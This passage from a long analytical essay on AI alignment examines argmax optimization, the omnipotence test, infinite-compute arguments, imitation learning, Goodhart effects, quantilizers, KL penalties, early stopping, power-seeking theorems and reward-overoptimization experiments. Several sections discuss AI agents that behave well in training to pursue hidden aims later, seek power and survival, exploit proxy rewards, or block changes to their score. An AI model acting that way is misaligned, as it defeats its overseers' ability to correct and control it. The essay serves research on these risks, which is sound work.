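Danaher found this alarming because no amount of evidence could then rule out a later betrayal. Yudkowsky accepts that for evidence from short-term behavior, but not for all evidence. For example, a tamper-proof record of the system's thoughts might capture its first idea of hiding something, before it had learned to hide such ideas. The formula also implies that behavioral tests remain useful for a system that can't recognize a test, or can't act consistently on what it recognizes. Such a system will sometimes fail, so a long run of passes is real evidence about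 it, though weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

Gradual progress helps if it produces warnings. The tickling in the fable was a warning, but the programmers blocked the behavior without changing the goal behind it. If they had changed the goal, the fable would have ended there. Context change is therefore a reason to distrust an inference from a weak system to a strong one, but whether such an inference fails depends on what the developers learn along the way.

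### Whether agents that hold back will lose

Dai gave another reason to take argmax seriously. He wrote that an AI that doesn't use argmax, or come as close to it as possible, will lose a fair fight against another developer's AI that does. By a fair fight he meant something like economic competition from equal starting points. He concluded that it would be good if alignment didn't require giving up argmax.

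Turner thought this was exactly backwards, because argmax wastes computing power, first on finding the plans most likely to fool the agent and then on not being fooled by them. Dai asked whether an agent that ruled out large parts of the space of plans wasn't still taking the argmax over the rest. Turner considered this a misleading description of how people and realistic agents think.

Turner's objection works against literal argmax, but Dai had included agents that merely approximate it. For example, a chess program that looks six moves ahead, with 30 legal moves in each position, has 729 million final positions to consider. Alpha-beta pruning skips any line that cannot affect the choice. In the best case, the program examines about 54,000 of those positions and still picks a move with the same score as the full search would find. An agent can thus save nearly all of the computation and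 still arrive at the extreme plan. Turner's agent instead skips plans where it expects its own judgment to be unreliable. That rule makes it safer, but an agent that saves computation won't necessarily have such a rule.

Competition also doesn't reward every kind of maximizing. A company whose planner chooses plans it overrates will lose money, just as evaluation-child would do badly in a job if he spent his days drawing symbols on a blackboard. Competition favors agents that judge correctly what will win. That is bad for people if winning involves exploiting them or taking what they need, but it makes Turner's worst case, the agent that fools itself, less likely to survive.

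*Agency and Coherence* explains why competition might matter more after training than during it. In an environment without other agents, an agent with circular preferences loses money only if it happens to meet a sequence of offers that exploits them. Among coherent agents, another agent will look for such preferences and make those offers. But machine-learning models are generally trained without other agents, with notable exceptions, so this pressure is mostly absent during training.

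The same disagreement returned in 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026) described the essay in *Fortune* as a 20,000-word warning about imminent risks from AI. Amodei nevertheless rejects the assumption that a model must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, and says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically far more complex. One critic replied online that this complexity is irrelevant. The critic argued that a system with no tendency to seek power won't be powerful enough for what its makers want, and that even if it is, someone else can build a stronger system that does seek power.

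A defender of Amodei answered with the example of an AI that writes software. In theory it could improve its chances of finishing by taking over the world first, and it might understand that argument. But it doesn't act on the argument, because training has shaped it to do the things that produce good code, not to maximize the probability that the code exists. The critic accepted that such a system might be possible and that current training might even produce one. The remaining claim is that a more ruthless system would beat it. That is plausible where a system can win by any means, but much less so where customers, courts and rival developers can punish a system for the behavior that is supposed to give it the advantage.

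### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be a disaster, he regards the program as faulty, even if the AI will never have such power. He compares this to a rocket whose engines would explode during an alignment of four planets. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, NASA's engineers would conclude that the program had a serious bug and that some general case was going wrong.

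A system can pass the test by stopping, so the test is less demanding than it sounds. Programmers who plan to watch for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one are assuming that no gain will come faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would instead have the system detect capabilities that nobody has approved and suspend its own operation until somebody approves them. He also favors planning from a list of permitted actions rather than forbidden ones. If a million new options appear overnight, the permitted list already excludes them, but programmers would have had to anticipate them all to forbid them.

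He accepts barriers that rely on the system's weakness, but as a second line of defense behind a design that is safe without them. For example, developers might put the computer in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the system comes to want unauthorized contact with the outside world.

In the comments on Arbital, one reader doubted that every form of the test was worth passing. The reader argued that an AI system may have many parts, and that it would be ambitious to require the system to stay safe even if one part became all-knowing while the others stayed the same. The reader didn't expect one part to get so far ahead unnoticed, and thought developers could say fairly precisely how large a gap between parts would be tolerable. A second participant replied that a good design should detect a part that had got too far ahead, and then limit it or shut it down. A third said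 the reader had called the scenario unlikely but had not said that the system would be safe if it happened.

The rocket comparison is strongest when the imagined condition reveals a flaw that could also appear under ordinary conditions. A planner that already searches for ways around its restrictions but fails to find any has such a flaw. Other designs have no such flaw and are safe within known limits, just as a car's brakes can be reliable even though they would fail at ten times the speed of sound. Yudkowsky would answer that engineers know how fast a car can go, but nobody can put a reliable upper limit on what an advanced AI can do. The disagreement is then about how well people can measure and control the power of their systems.

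The test is also hard to apply to neural networks, because it isn't clear what giving them unlimited power would mean. A chess program that searches for the best move has a setting for how far ahead it looks, and one can imagine raising that setting without limit. A trained network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. Making it much more capable usually means training another network, giving it more time to reason or connecting it to tools, and each of these changes might affect its behavior differently. The test therefore has a definite answer only once someone specifies how the system would gain the added power.

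### Whether unlimited computing power makes the problem easier

Yudkowsky defends unbounded analysis partly by claiming that if nobody can solve a problem with infinite computing power, nobody can solve it with less. This is plainly true for chess, because computing power only helps the player and any method that works on a small computer also works on a large one.

In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2020) looks for the difficult parts of alignment by asking what would still go wrong if a system's model of the world were as good as possible. Computing power and data are growing quickly, so he treats them as abundant, along with anything they make possible, such as accurate prediction. He compares them to gas stations on a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The driver can ignore them when planning the route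 because they are everywhere, whereas someone with an electric car would have to plan around charging stations.

John Maxwell objected in the comments that some failures appear only in the limit. His example was the "malign universal prior". An ideal predictor considers every computable explanation of its data, and some of these contain intelligent beings who might shape its predictions to influence whoever relies on them. No existing algorithm has this problem, and nobody expects to build the ideal predictor. Maxwell thought the important question was whether a problem results from scaling up any algorithm or is a quirk of one particular infinite algorithm.

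Wentworth agreed that trouble with one infinite algorithm doesn't prove a problem hard. He explained that his method removes a constraint, and that removing a constraint can never make a problem harder. Let $F(c)$ be the set of acceptable designs that need at most an amount $c$ of computing power. Then

$$F(c) \subseteq F(c') \quad \text{whenever } c \leq c',$$

because designers with a larger computer are free to leave part of it idle. If $F(\infty)$ is empty, every $F(c)$ is empty too. Designers may use the ideal predictor, but nobody makes them use it, and if avoiding it solves the problem then the problem was easy all along.

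This is correct as long as the extra power is optional. Now let $G(c)$ be the set of designs that stay safe when the system actually uses an amount $c$ of computing power. This set can shrink as $c$ grows. If each plan again has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to disaster, a planner that considers 100 plans has only about a 0.01 percent risk, while an unlimited one is almost certain to fail. Giving the system more computing power strengthens what designers are trying to make safe, so in this respect the bounded problem is easier than the unbounded one.

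Wentworth could reply that designers with an infinite computer can still run the planner that looks at 100 plans. They can, unless a rival forces them to use the additional power by building a stronger system, or the agent obtains that power for itself. The step from "unsafe with infinite computing power" to "unsafe with less" therefore depends on the claims about competition and self-improvement.

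Knowing that a problem can be solved in principle is also different from knowing how to solve it in practice. An infinite computer could sort a list by trying every order until it found the right one. For 20 items, it would try up to about 2.4 billion billion orders, while merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 69 comparisons and does not approximate the exhaustive search. The idealized solution was more useful in chess, where practical programs kept the idea of a search tree, but 47 years still passed between Shannon's paper and the computer Deep Blue's victory over the world champion. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Wentworth's post, expected good finite algorithms to approach some tidy behavior in the limit, and thought that behavior was often easier to discover first. This is a reasonable way to choose where to start research, but the sorting example shows that it can fail.

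### Which limit a system approaches

All of these arguments rely on a limit that a system approaches as it becomes more capable, but a system can approach more than one. A planner that examines more options gets closer to finding the one that scores highest on its own measure. A network trained longer on a reward gets closer to whatever policy earns the most reward, including reward its trainers give by mistake. A network that learns to predict people gets closer to behaving like them.

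In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an ideal predictor of human behavior would probably be safe. Hutter invented AIXI, and both authors believe that some other kinds of AI could be dangerous. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly. Stronger optimization makes an imitator safer because it makes such behavior less likely.

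Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. One, from David Krueger, is that an imitator might learn to "do this as well as possible", because that rule is simpler than "do this as a human would", and then seize resources. They reply that the imitator has to explain all of its training data, that even very thorough people don't take over the world to make sure of a result, and that an AI clever enough to do so could surely tell the difference. They also reject the malign prior, because they argue that a hypothesis in which simulated beings choose a world and broadcast observations from it is more complicated than one that specifies the world directly.

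In their argument about deception, Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a trained system might contain an agent that behaves well during training in order to pursue its own aims later. Cohen and Hutter reply that in an imitator, another part of the network would have to work out what a human would do, and the agent would only have to approve the result. Since approving takes no intelligence, they argue, training would tend to put the agent's parameters to better use, and the agent would have no way to protect them. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

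The main counterargument is that an imitator could give rise to a powerful optimizer without being one itself. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a text predictor with no desires, no memory and no plans that last beyond a few seconds. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that queries the model for ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all of the code. The user doesn't run the program, but if somebody did, some of the resulting programs might start to keep records, coordinate their copies and rewrite themselves, until together they formed a powerful optimizer. This could happen without the model wanting it, because the model was asked for a good way to get paperclips and a self-improving agent is one.

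The story doesn't directly refute Cohen and Hutter, because its predictor goes beyond perfect imitation. It has better intuition than any human who ever lived, and its makers have tuned it to give good answers. Yet an ordinary programmer could have written that first script, so a perfect imitator could write it too. The fact that no human has ever controlled the world is also weak evidence of what a million fast copies of a human could do together. Even if each answer is safe, the whole system may not be once people connect the answers to each other and to the world.

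Current language models complicate this further, because Cohen and Hutter's limit covers only the first stage of their training. Reinforcement learning then moves the system towards whatever earns reward, starting from the human-like habits it already has. How much of those habits survives depends on the particular training run and cannot be determined from either limit.

### The cost of designing for a limit nobody reaches

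Preparing for the ideal maximizer could waste research effort if systems never come near it. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* expects most safety research on strongly coherent agents, such as work on decision theory, to be useless for aligning real systems, because powerful systems will differ from such agents in important ways. It says the focus on these agents probably set the field back. It also argues that deep learning seems unlikely to produce them, and that neither humans nor any other animals are examples.

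Besides taking research time, these precautions limit what a system can do. A system that pauses whenever it gains an unapproved ability will do less work than one that carries on, and a system limited to a list of permitted plans will miss good plans that nobody thought to include. If Dai is right about competition, developers who accept these limits may lose to developers who don't. Designers might also reject methods that would have been safe at the level of power their systems actually reach.

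Some dangers disappear in the limit of capability. An agent that is brilliant at engineering but poor at predicting people might harm them through misunderstanding, a danger that perfect prediction would remove. A commenter on Arbital complained that Yudkowsky alternates between saying that researchers should concentrate on extremely powerful agents and saying that the main difficulties come at intermediate levels, where a system is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter wanted methods of control that work across a wide range of abilities, and an analysis that assumes perfect prediction can't show whether a method does.

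Arbital similarly advises developers not to let a system's safety depend on the assumption that an advanced agent will be coherent, unless they have further safeguards. Relying on the agent to stay incoherent is also risky, because the design fails if later training removes the incoherence. For a system between these extremes, developers need to know how much harm each further step of optimization does, and they can't learn that from the limit alone.

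## What mathematics says about partial optimization

If a mathematical model specifies how a system's score relates to what its designers want, researchers can calculate the effect of each further step of optimization. In some of these models, further optimization always helps. In others, the benefit fades or the designers end up worse off than when they started, sometimes long before the system finds its highest-scoring option.

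### Choosing the best of many options

Suppose each option has a true value $V$ and a score $U = V + X$, where the error $X$ is independent of $V$. The designers compare $n$ options and take the one with the highest score. If $V$ and $X$ both follow a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one), an option with score $u$ has an average true value of

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,u = \frac{u}{2}.$$

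The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The scores combine two sources of variation, so they are more spread out by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the winning score averages 4.58. Half of that, 2.29, is real value, which makes the winner better than about 99 percent of the other options. With a million options, the average real value rises to 3.44.

This result depends on how rare very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what errors of this kind do to a system that optimizes an imperfect reward. One of their illustrations uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which the probability of a value above $x$ falls roughly as $1/x^3$.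 If the errors follow that distribution while the true values stay normal, numerical integration gives a very different result:

| Options compared | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.03 |

The difference arises because the most likely way to reach a high score depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, an option that scores 10 most likely has a value of about 5 and an error of about 5, because a value or an error large enough to reach 10 alone is far less likely. With heavy-tailed errors, an error above 10 occurs about once in a thousand options, while a true value above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. Nearly all the top-scoring options therefore have ordinary values and very large errors.

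Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for a slightly different rule, which picks at random among the options that score above a threshold $t$. If the errors are independent of the true values and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense), and large true values are sufficiently rarer than large errors, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \geq t] = E[V].$$

They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means only that the optimization achieves nothing. They also prove the opposite for independent errors whose tails fall off fast enough, as those of normally distributed errors do. With such errors, raising the threshold increases true value without limit, provided true value has no upper limit.

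Selection can leave the designers worse off on average than choosing at random only if the errors are related to the options' true values. If the errors are independent of those values, a more valuable option always has at least as good a chance of being selected as a less valuable one.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which selecting for high scores stops helping even though the errors are light-tailed. True values are standard normal, and only options worth between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normal with a variance of 4. Scores are right on average for options of every value. An option can score 10 by being worth 10, which almost never happens, or by being worth between −1 and 1 and having an error of 9 or more, which happens a few times in a million. The highest scores therefore go to options in that range, and the winner's value never rises much above 1. They put the limit at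 0, but it should be 1, because the better options in that range need slightly smaller errors to win. If only options worth less than −1 had errors, strong selection would choose bad options almost every time.

It isn't clear which case applies to trained networks. Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. The scores were roughly normally distributed in two of three samples and ambiguous in the third, which consisted of random tokens. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too. If the errors were also independent of the true values, optimizing against these models would keep improving true performance. But other researchers have measured true performance falling as optimization continues, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true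 values.

### Goods that share resources with the score

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes one way a score can conflict with true value. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the score includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. A constraint limits how much of all the attributes the world can have at once, so a system that keeps raising its score will eventually have to take resources from the attributes the score omits. The constraint thus provides the link between the score and the variables it ignores that Russell's warning about extreme values needs.

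The paper's example is a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total benefit is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the score.

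Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system raises revenue and engagement equally, which lowers the other two equally until they reach zero. At first this helps, because the service had neglected revenue and engagement. The total peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7, and ends at 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The score, which counts only revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

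The total starts to fall when the score reaches 71 percent of its maximum, but it doesn't drop below its starting level until the score reaches 99 percent. From this starting point, only near-perfect optimization leaves people worse off. The better the initial state of the world, the less optimization it takes to make it worse. If diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each and revenue and engagement at 3 each, people are worse off once the score passes about 90 percent of its maximum. If all four attributes start at 5, any increase in the score does harm.

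Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as one likes, whichever attributes the designers leave out and whatever method the system uses. The theorem has two main conditions:

- changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less as it grows;
- some omitted attribute can fall far enough to do great damage.

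The second condition fails in the example above, where the attributes can't go below zero, so the total stops falling at 14.1.

The proof also assumes that the system's score eventually gets as close as possible to its maximum. So it doesn't apply to a network whose training ends earlier, or one that has learned habits and never pushes the score further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't claim to predict when the decline begins, but they show that a designer who leaves something out of the score can't rely on a better optimizer to make up for it.

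They also study two ways the designers could prevent the loss. The system could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that a higher score always means a better world, but nobody knows how to specify a long list of things to leave alone. Or the designers could revise the score as the world changes. If they know nothing about how the system behaves between revisions, the safest policy is to switch it off at once, because it might sacrifice much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. A system that never wastes resources is safer. The designers can score it on the attributes they currently care about most, let it make small improvements and update the list. This works only if they react faster than the system changes the world and the system doesn't stop them from changing its score.

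### Limiting how far a system departs from ordinary behavior

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilizers as a way to limit optimization without knowing what the score omits. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of ordinary actions, such as those human traders might take. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

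If $\gamma(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, then

$$Q(a) \leq \frac{\gamma(a)}{q},$$

because the quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the rest by $1/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$E_Q[c] \leq \frac{1}{q} E_\gamma[c].$$

At $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer multiplies the expected harm by at most 100. If an ordinary trader's action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, the chance for the quantilizer's action is at most one in 10,000. Over 1,000 such choices, the risk is at most 10 percent. The bound holds even if every action that causes a crash is among the top scorers and nobody knows which actions those are.

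The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption for bases made up of human demonstrations. A teacher writing the reward may forget some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The original guarantee also requires that the effects the score omits are never beneficial. If they can include large benefits, these can cancel the harms in the average, so a good average no longer shows that serious harm is rare.

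The figure of 10 percent over 1,000 choices also depends on ordinary actions remaining equally safe in every situation the quantilizer gets into. Suppose a crash requires three unusual trades in a row, each of which a human trader would make 1 percent of the time. A human would make all three about once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that picks each trade separately could be certain to make all three, if each scores well. After the first two, a third trade chosen as a human would choose it has a 1 percent chance of causing the crash, rather than one in a million, so ordinary actions are no longer equally safe. The designers can avoid this by applying the quantilizer to whole sequences of trades, but they then need a base distribution over sequences.

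Quantilizers also give up some performance in the model with normal errors, where one that picks from the top 1 percent gets an average true value of 1.88, compared with 2.29 for picking the best of 1,000 options. With the heavy-tailed errors, however, the quantilizer gets 0.63 and picking the best option gets 0.35. The designers would lose true value by selecting harder in that case, even though neither method does any damage in this model.

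*Explained simply quantilizers* notes that designers can choose the fraction $q$ according to how much risk they will accept. But hard tasks require a small $q$. If only one ordinary action in a billion would solve a problem, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to solve it reliably. The bound then multiplies a one-in-a-million risk by a billion, so it no longer rules anything out.

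A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler method that works almost as well as a quantilizer: sample $N$ ordinary actions and take the best. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most $N$, so if each human-like action carried a one-in-a-million risk, the best of 1,000 would carry a risk of at most one in a thousand. Comparing many options can therefore be fairly safe if they come from a safe source, which is why Shah wanted to know how Turner's agent came up with its plans. The comment also summarizes Taylor's theorem that no other method can do better than a quantilizer if designers know only a limit on the average harm under ordinary behavior.

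### Penalizing drift from a starting model

Companies that train language models on human feedback often use a looser limit. They reward the model for text that a reward model rates highly, and they penalize it for drifting away from the model that they started with. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

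where $Q(x)$ is the probability that the original model produces text $x$ and $P(x)$ the probability that the trained one does. A quantilizer limits the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ for every single text, whereas the KL divergence limits only an average of its logarithm.

Kwa and colleagues show that this difference can be serious. Suppose the original model's scores follow the t-distribution from the earlier example, so that about one text in 900 million scores above 1,000. A new model could produce such texts 1 percent of the time and otherwise write as before. That would raise the average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15, compared with 5.9 for taking the best of 1,000 texts. Yet the new model would be about nine million times more likely to produce a text scoring above 1,000. Using even rarer, higher-scoring texts could achieve the same gain in average score with an arbitrarily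 small divergence.

If errors cause the high scores, true value barely changes, because the model still writes 99 percent of its texts as before. The theorem doesn't rule out that the extreme texts are harmful. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty increases true value without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent.

Kwa and colleagues' result for heavy tails shows that a model with a high score and little drift exists, but not that training would find one. They think it more likely that score and drift would both grow during training, in which case true value could grow too. Designers could also cap the reward, but that can create a different error. For example, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to care about gains or losses beyond the cap.

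### Stopping before the true reward falls

Designers can also limit optimization by stopping it early, if they know when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for problems with a finite number of situations and actions. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. This makes each possible policy a point in a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space.

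Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a face of the solid, and then moves it along the face. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, both increase until the policy reaches the first face. But the policy changes direction at each new face, and after a change the true reward may fall while the proxy still rises. This can happen well before the proxy reaches its maximum.

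The stopping rule follows from the angles. Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is currently moving. The true reward can fall only if $\varphi + \theta$ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as

$$\cos \varphi < \sin \theta.$$

Since $\cos \varphi$ measures how quickly the proxy rises for a given change in the policy, the designers can stop when this rate falls below $\sin \theta$ times its value without obstacles. If they know that the proxy is at most 30 degrees off, they should stop once the rate has fallen to half that value.

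Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems, such as mazes on a grid. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3 percent of cases without the rule and never fell with it. But because the rule stops optimization as soon as *any* true reward within the angle might start to fall, it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem.

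The guarantee also requires a correct upper limit on the angle. If the real angle is larger than the designers believe, the result can be as bad as if they hadn't stopped early. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by comparing the proxy with expert judgments, which may be expensive. For a large network, the designers would also have to estimate how often it takes each action in each situation, which could be expensive and inaccurate.

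### Mistaking means for ends

The objection to unbounded analysis is most convincing when the harmful plan is remote and strange, like the molecular smiley faces. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe an error that makes a simple and accessible plan harmful. In their introductory example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she thinks they are healthier. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

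One mathematical example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, which it can leave with a probability of only $\varepsilon$ at each step. To reach its goal, which has a large reward $M$, it has to pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay indefinitely. From the goal it returns to the common state.

Let $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designers give the intermediate state a reward of 1, because being there is progress towards the goal. A full round earns about 0.21 per step by this faulty score, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the score will stay there forever and get a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

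The agent doesn't have to go that far to cause harm. If it waits in the intermediate state for $k$ steps in each round before moving on, its true reward per step is

$$\frac{20-k}{101+k},$$

which falls with every extra step of waiting and reaches zero at $k = 20$. At that point its score is only a third of the maximum. In the recommendation example, by contrast, the system could reach 99 percent of its maximum score before people were worse off than at the start.

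Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for these three states, about scores that mix each state's true reward with its value as a route to later reward. However little that value counts in the score, a perfect maximizer ends up with the worst outcome if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. They also show that such a score could arise when people compare single steps and judge each by what they expect to follow, because a standard method of learning from their choices then treats the expected future as immediate reward.

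The theorem about slight mixing covers only this example, and the researchers leave a general version to future work. They also don't expect rewards learned in practice to fit their exact definition. Their best evidence that trained networks can fall into such a trap is an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The learned reward was high for climbing a ladder, a step towards completing the level, and the agent trained on it climbed to the top and stayed there. This outcome was harmless, and the agent could find it without searching far. Whether a more capable network would fall into a similar trap depends on how its designers learn the reward and whether they notice the problem.

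### Seeking power without being optimal

Unbounded analysis also predicts that agents with many different goals will try to survive and keep their options open. In 2021, Turner and several colleagues proved that doing so is optimal for most reward functions in certain environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents don't have to be optimal to have this tendency, which addresses the objection that trained agents aren't optimal.

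They illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and survival leads to the best outcome in the other four. An agent that maximizes value will therefore survive under most assignments, because survival leads to more outcomes. An agent that ignores the values and chooses one of the three outcomes at random also survives two times out of three.

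The general condition is that the agent be *retargetable*. Let $A$ be a small set of outcomes and $B$ a larger one. Suppose that every parameter setting that makes the agent prefer $A$ can be rearranged in $n$ ways that make it prefer $B$, and that no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting. Then at least $n$ times as many settings favor $B$ as favor $A$. The parameters might be the values of the outcomes or the rewards used in training. The condition fails for an agent that does the same thing whatever its parameters are.

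Turner and Tadepalli prove that the condition holds for many ways of making decisions, including a simple learner that tries out actions and then repeats the one that seemed best. This removes one objection to unbounded analysis, because an agent can fall well short of the optimum and still tend to keep its options open. The result is also consistent with Turner's view that trained agents need not pursue reward, because it only requires that the reward influence what the agent ends up doing.

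The theorem still assumes that the agent is competent. Choosing a random outcome and bringing it about is very different from acting at random, just as driving to a random address is different from turning the steering wheel at random. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an early deep-learning system that never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. No change to the rewards could send it elsewhere, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, because an algorithm is more useful if it can learn many tasks. If they are right, power-seeking would increase with capability and appear before agents came close to optimizing perfectly.

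The result depends on what the parameters describe. In the first room of the game, the agent can climb up, climb down, go left, go right or jump. Suppose it survives only by climbing down. If the parameters are rewards for the five actions, most assignments favor one of the other four, and the agent dies. If they are rewards for the situations the agent can reach later, most assignments favor climbing down. An agent therefore tends to survive only if its choices depend on distant outcomes, and nobody has proved that training a large network produces such an agent.

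"Most" also refers to a count of possible settings, with every rearrangement counting equally. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and they reject many that lead to bad behavior. To predict what a real network will do, we would need to know which rewards developers are likely to use and what goals the network learns from them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would instill different goals in a highly capable agent, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities.

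## Experiments that increase optimization pressure

Mathematics alone can't show which kind of error trained networks make. Experimenters can test this by increasing optimization pressure or a system's capability in steps. At each step, they record the proxy score and a stand-in for the true objective that they use only to check the results. In many experiments, both scores rise at first, then the stand-in falls while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers often call this Goodhart failure "reward hacking", though a system can cause it without wanting reward.

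### Optimizing against a learned judge

Measuring how good a language model's answers are after optimization against a reward model would require many human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The researchers used the gold model's preferences on about 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

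They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. For both methods, the researchers measured how far the result had moved from the original model by the KL divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

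If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method and proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

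The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaks at 100 responses, then by this formula choosing from 500 would lose only about 4 percent of the gain, and choosing from about five million would lose all of it.

A Goodhart failure therefore doesn't require a perfect optimizer. Even 60,000 responses are a tiny sample of the texts a language model could write, and the program that chooses among them does no planning. But the gold score declines gradually, so developers who can check it have plenty of time to notice the decline, and a moderate overshoot does little harm.

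Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell less when responses were optimized against them.

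Making the language model larger had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and their proxy scores exceeded their gold scores by almost the same amount. This counts somewhat against the argument that more capable systems exploit their scores more, although the experiment compared only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

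Some newer methods train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Its stand-in for the true objective was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that making agents more capable can lead to much more abrupt failures. They wrote nine faulty rewards and trained agents on them in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, and in the Atari game *Riverraid*. They mainly varied the size of the agents' networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tests they instead trained the agents for longer, let them act more precisely or gave them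 better observations.

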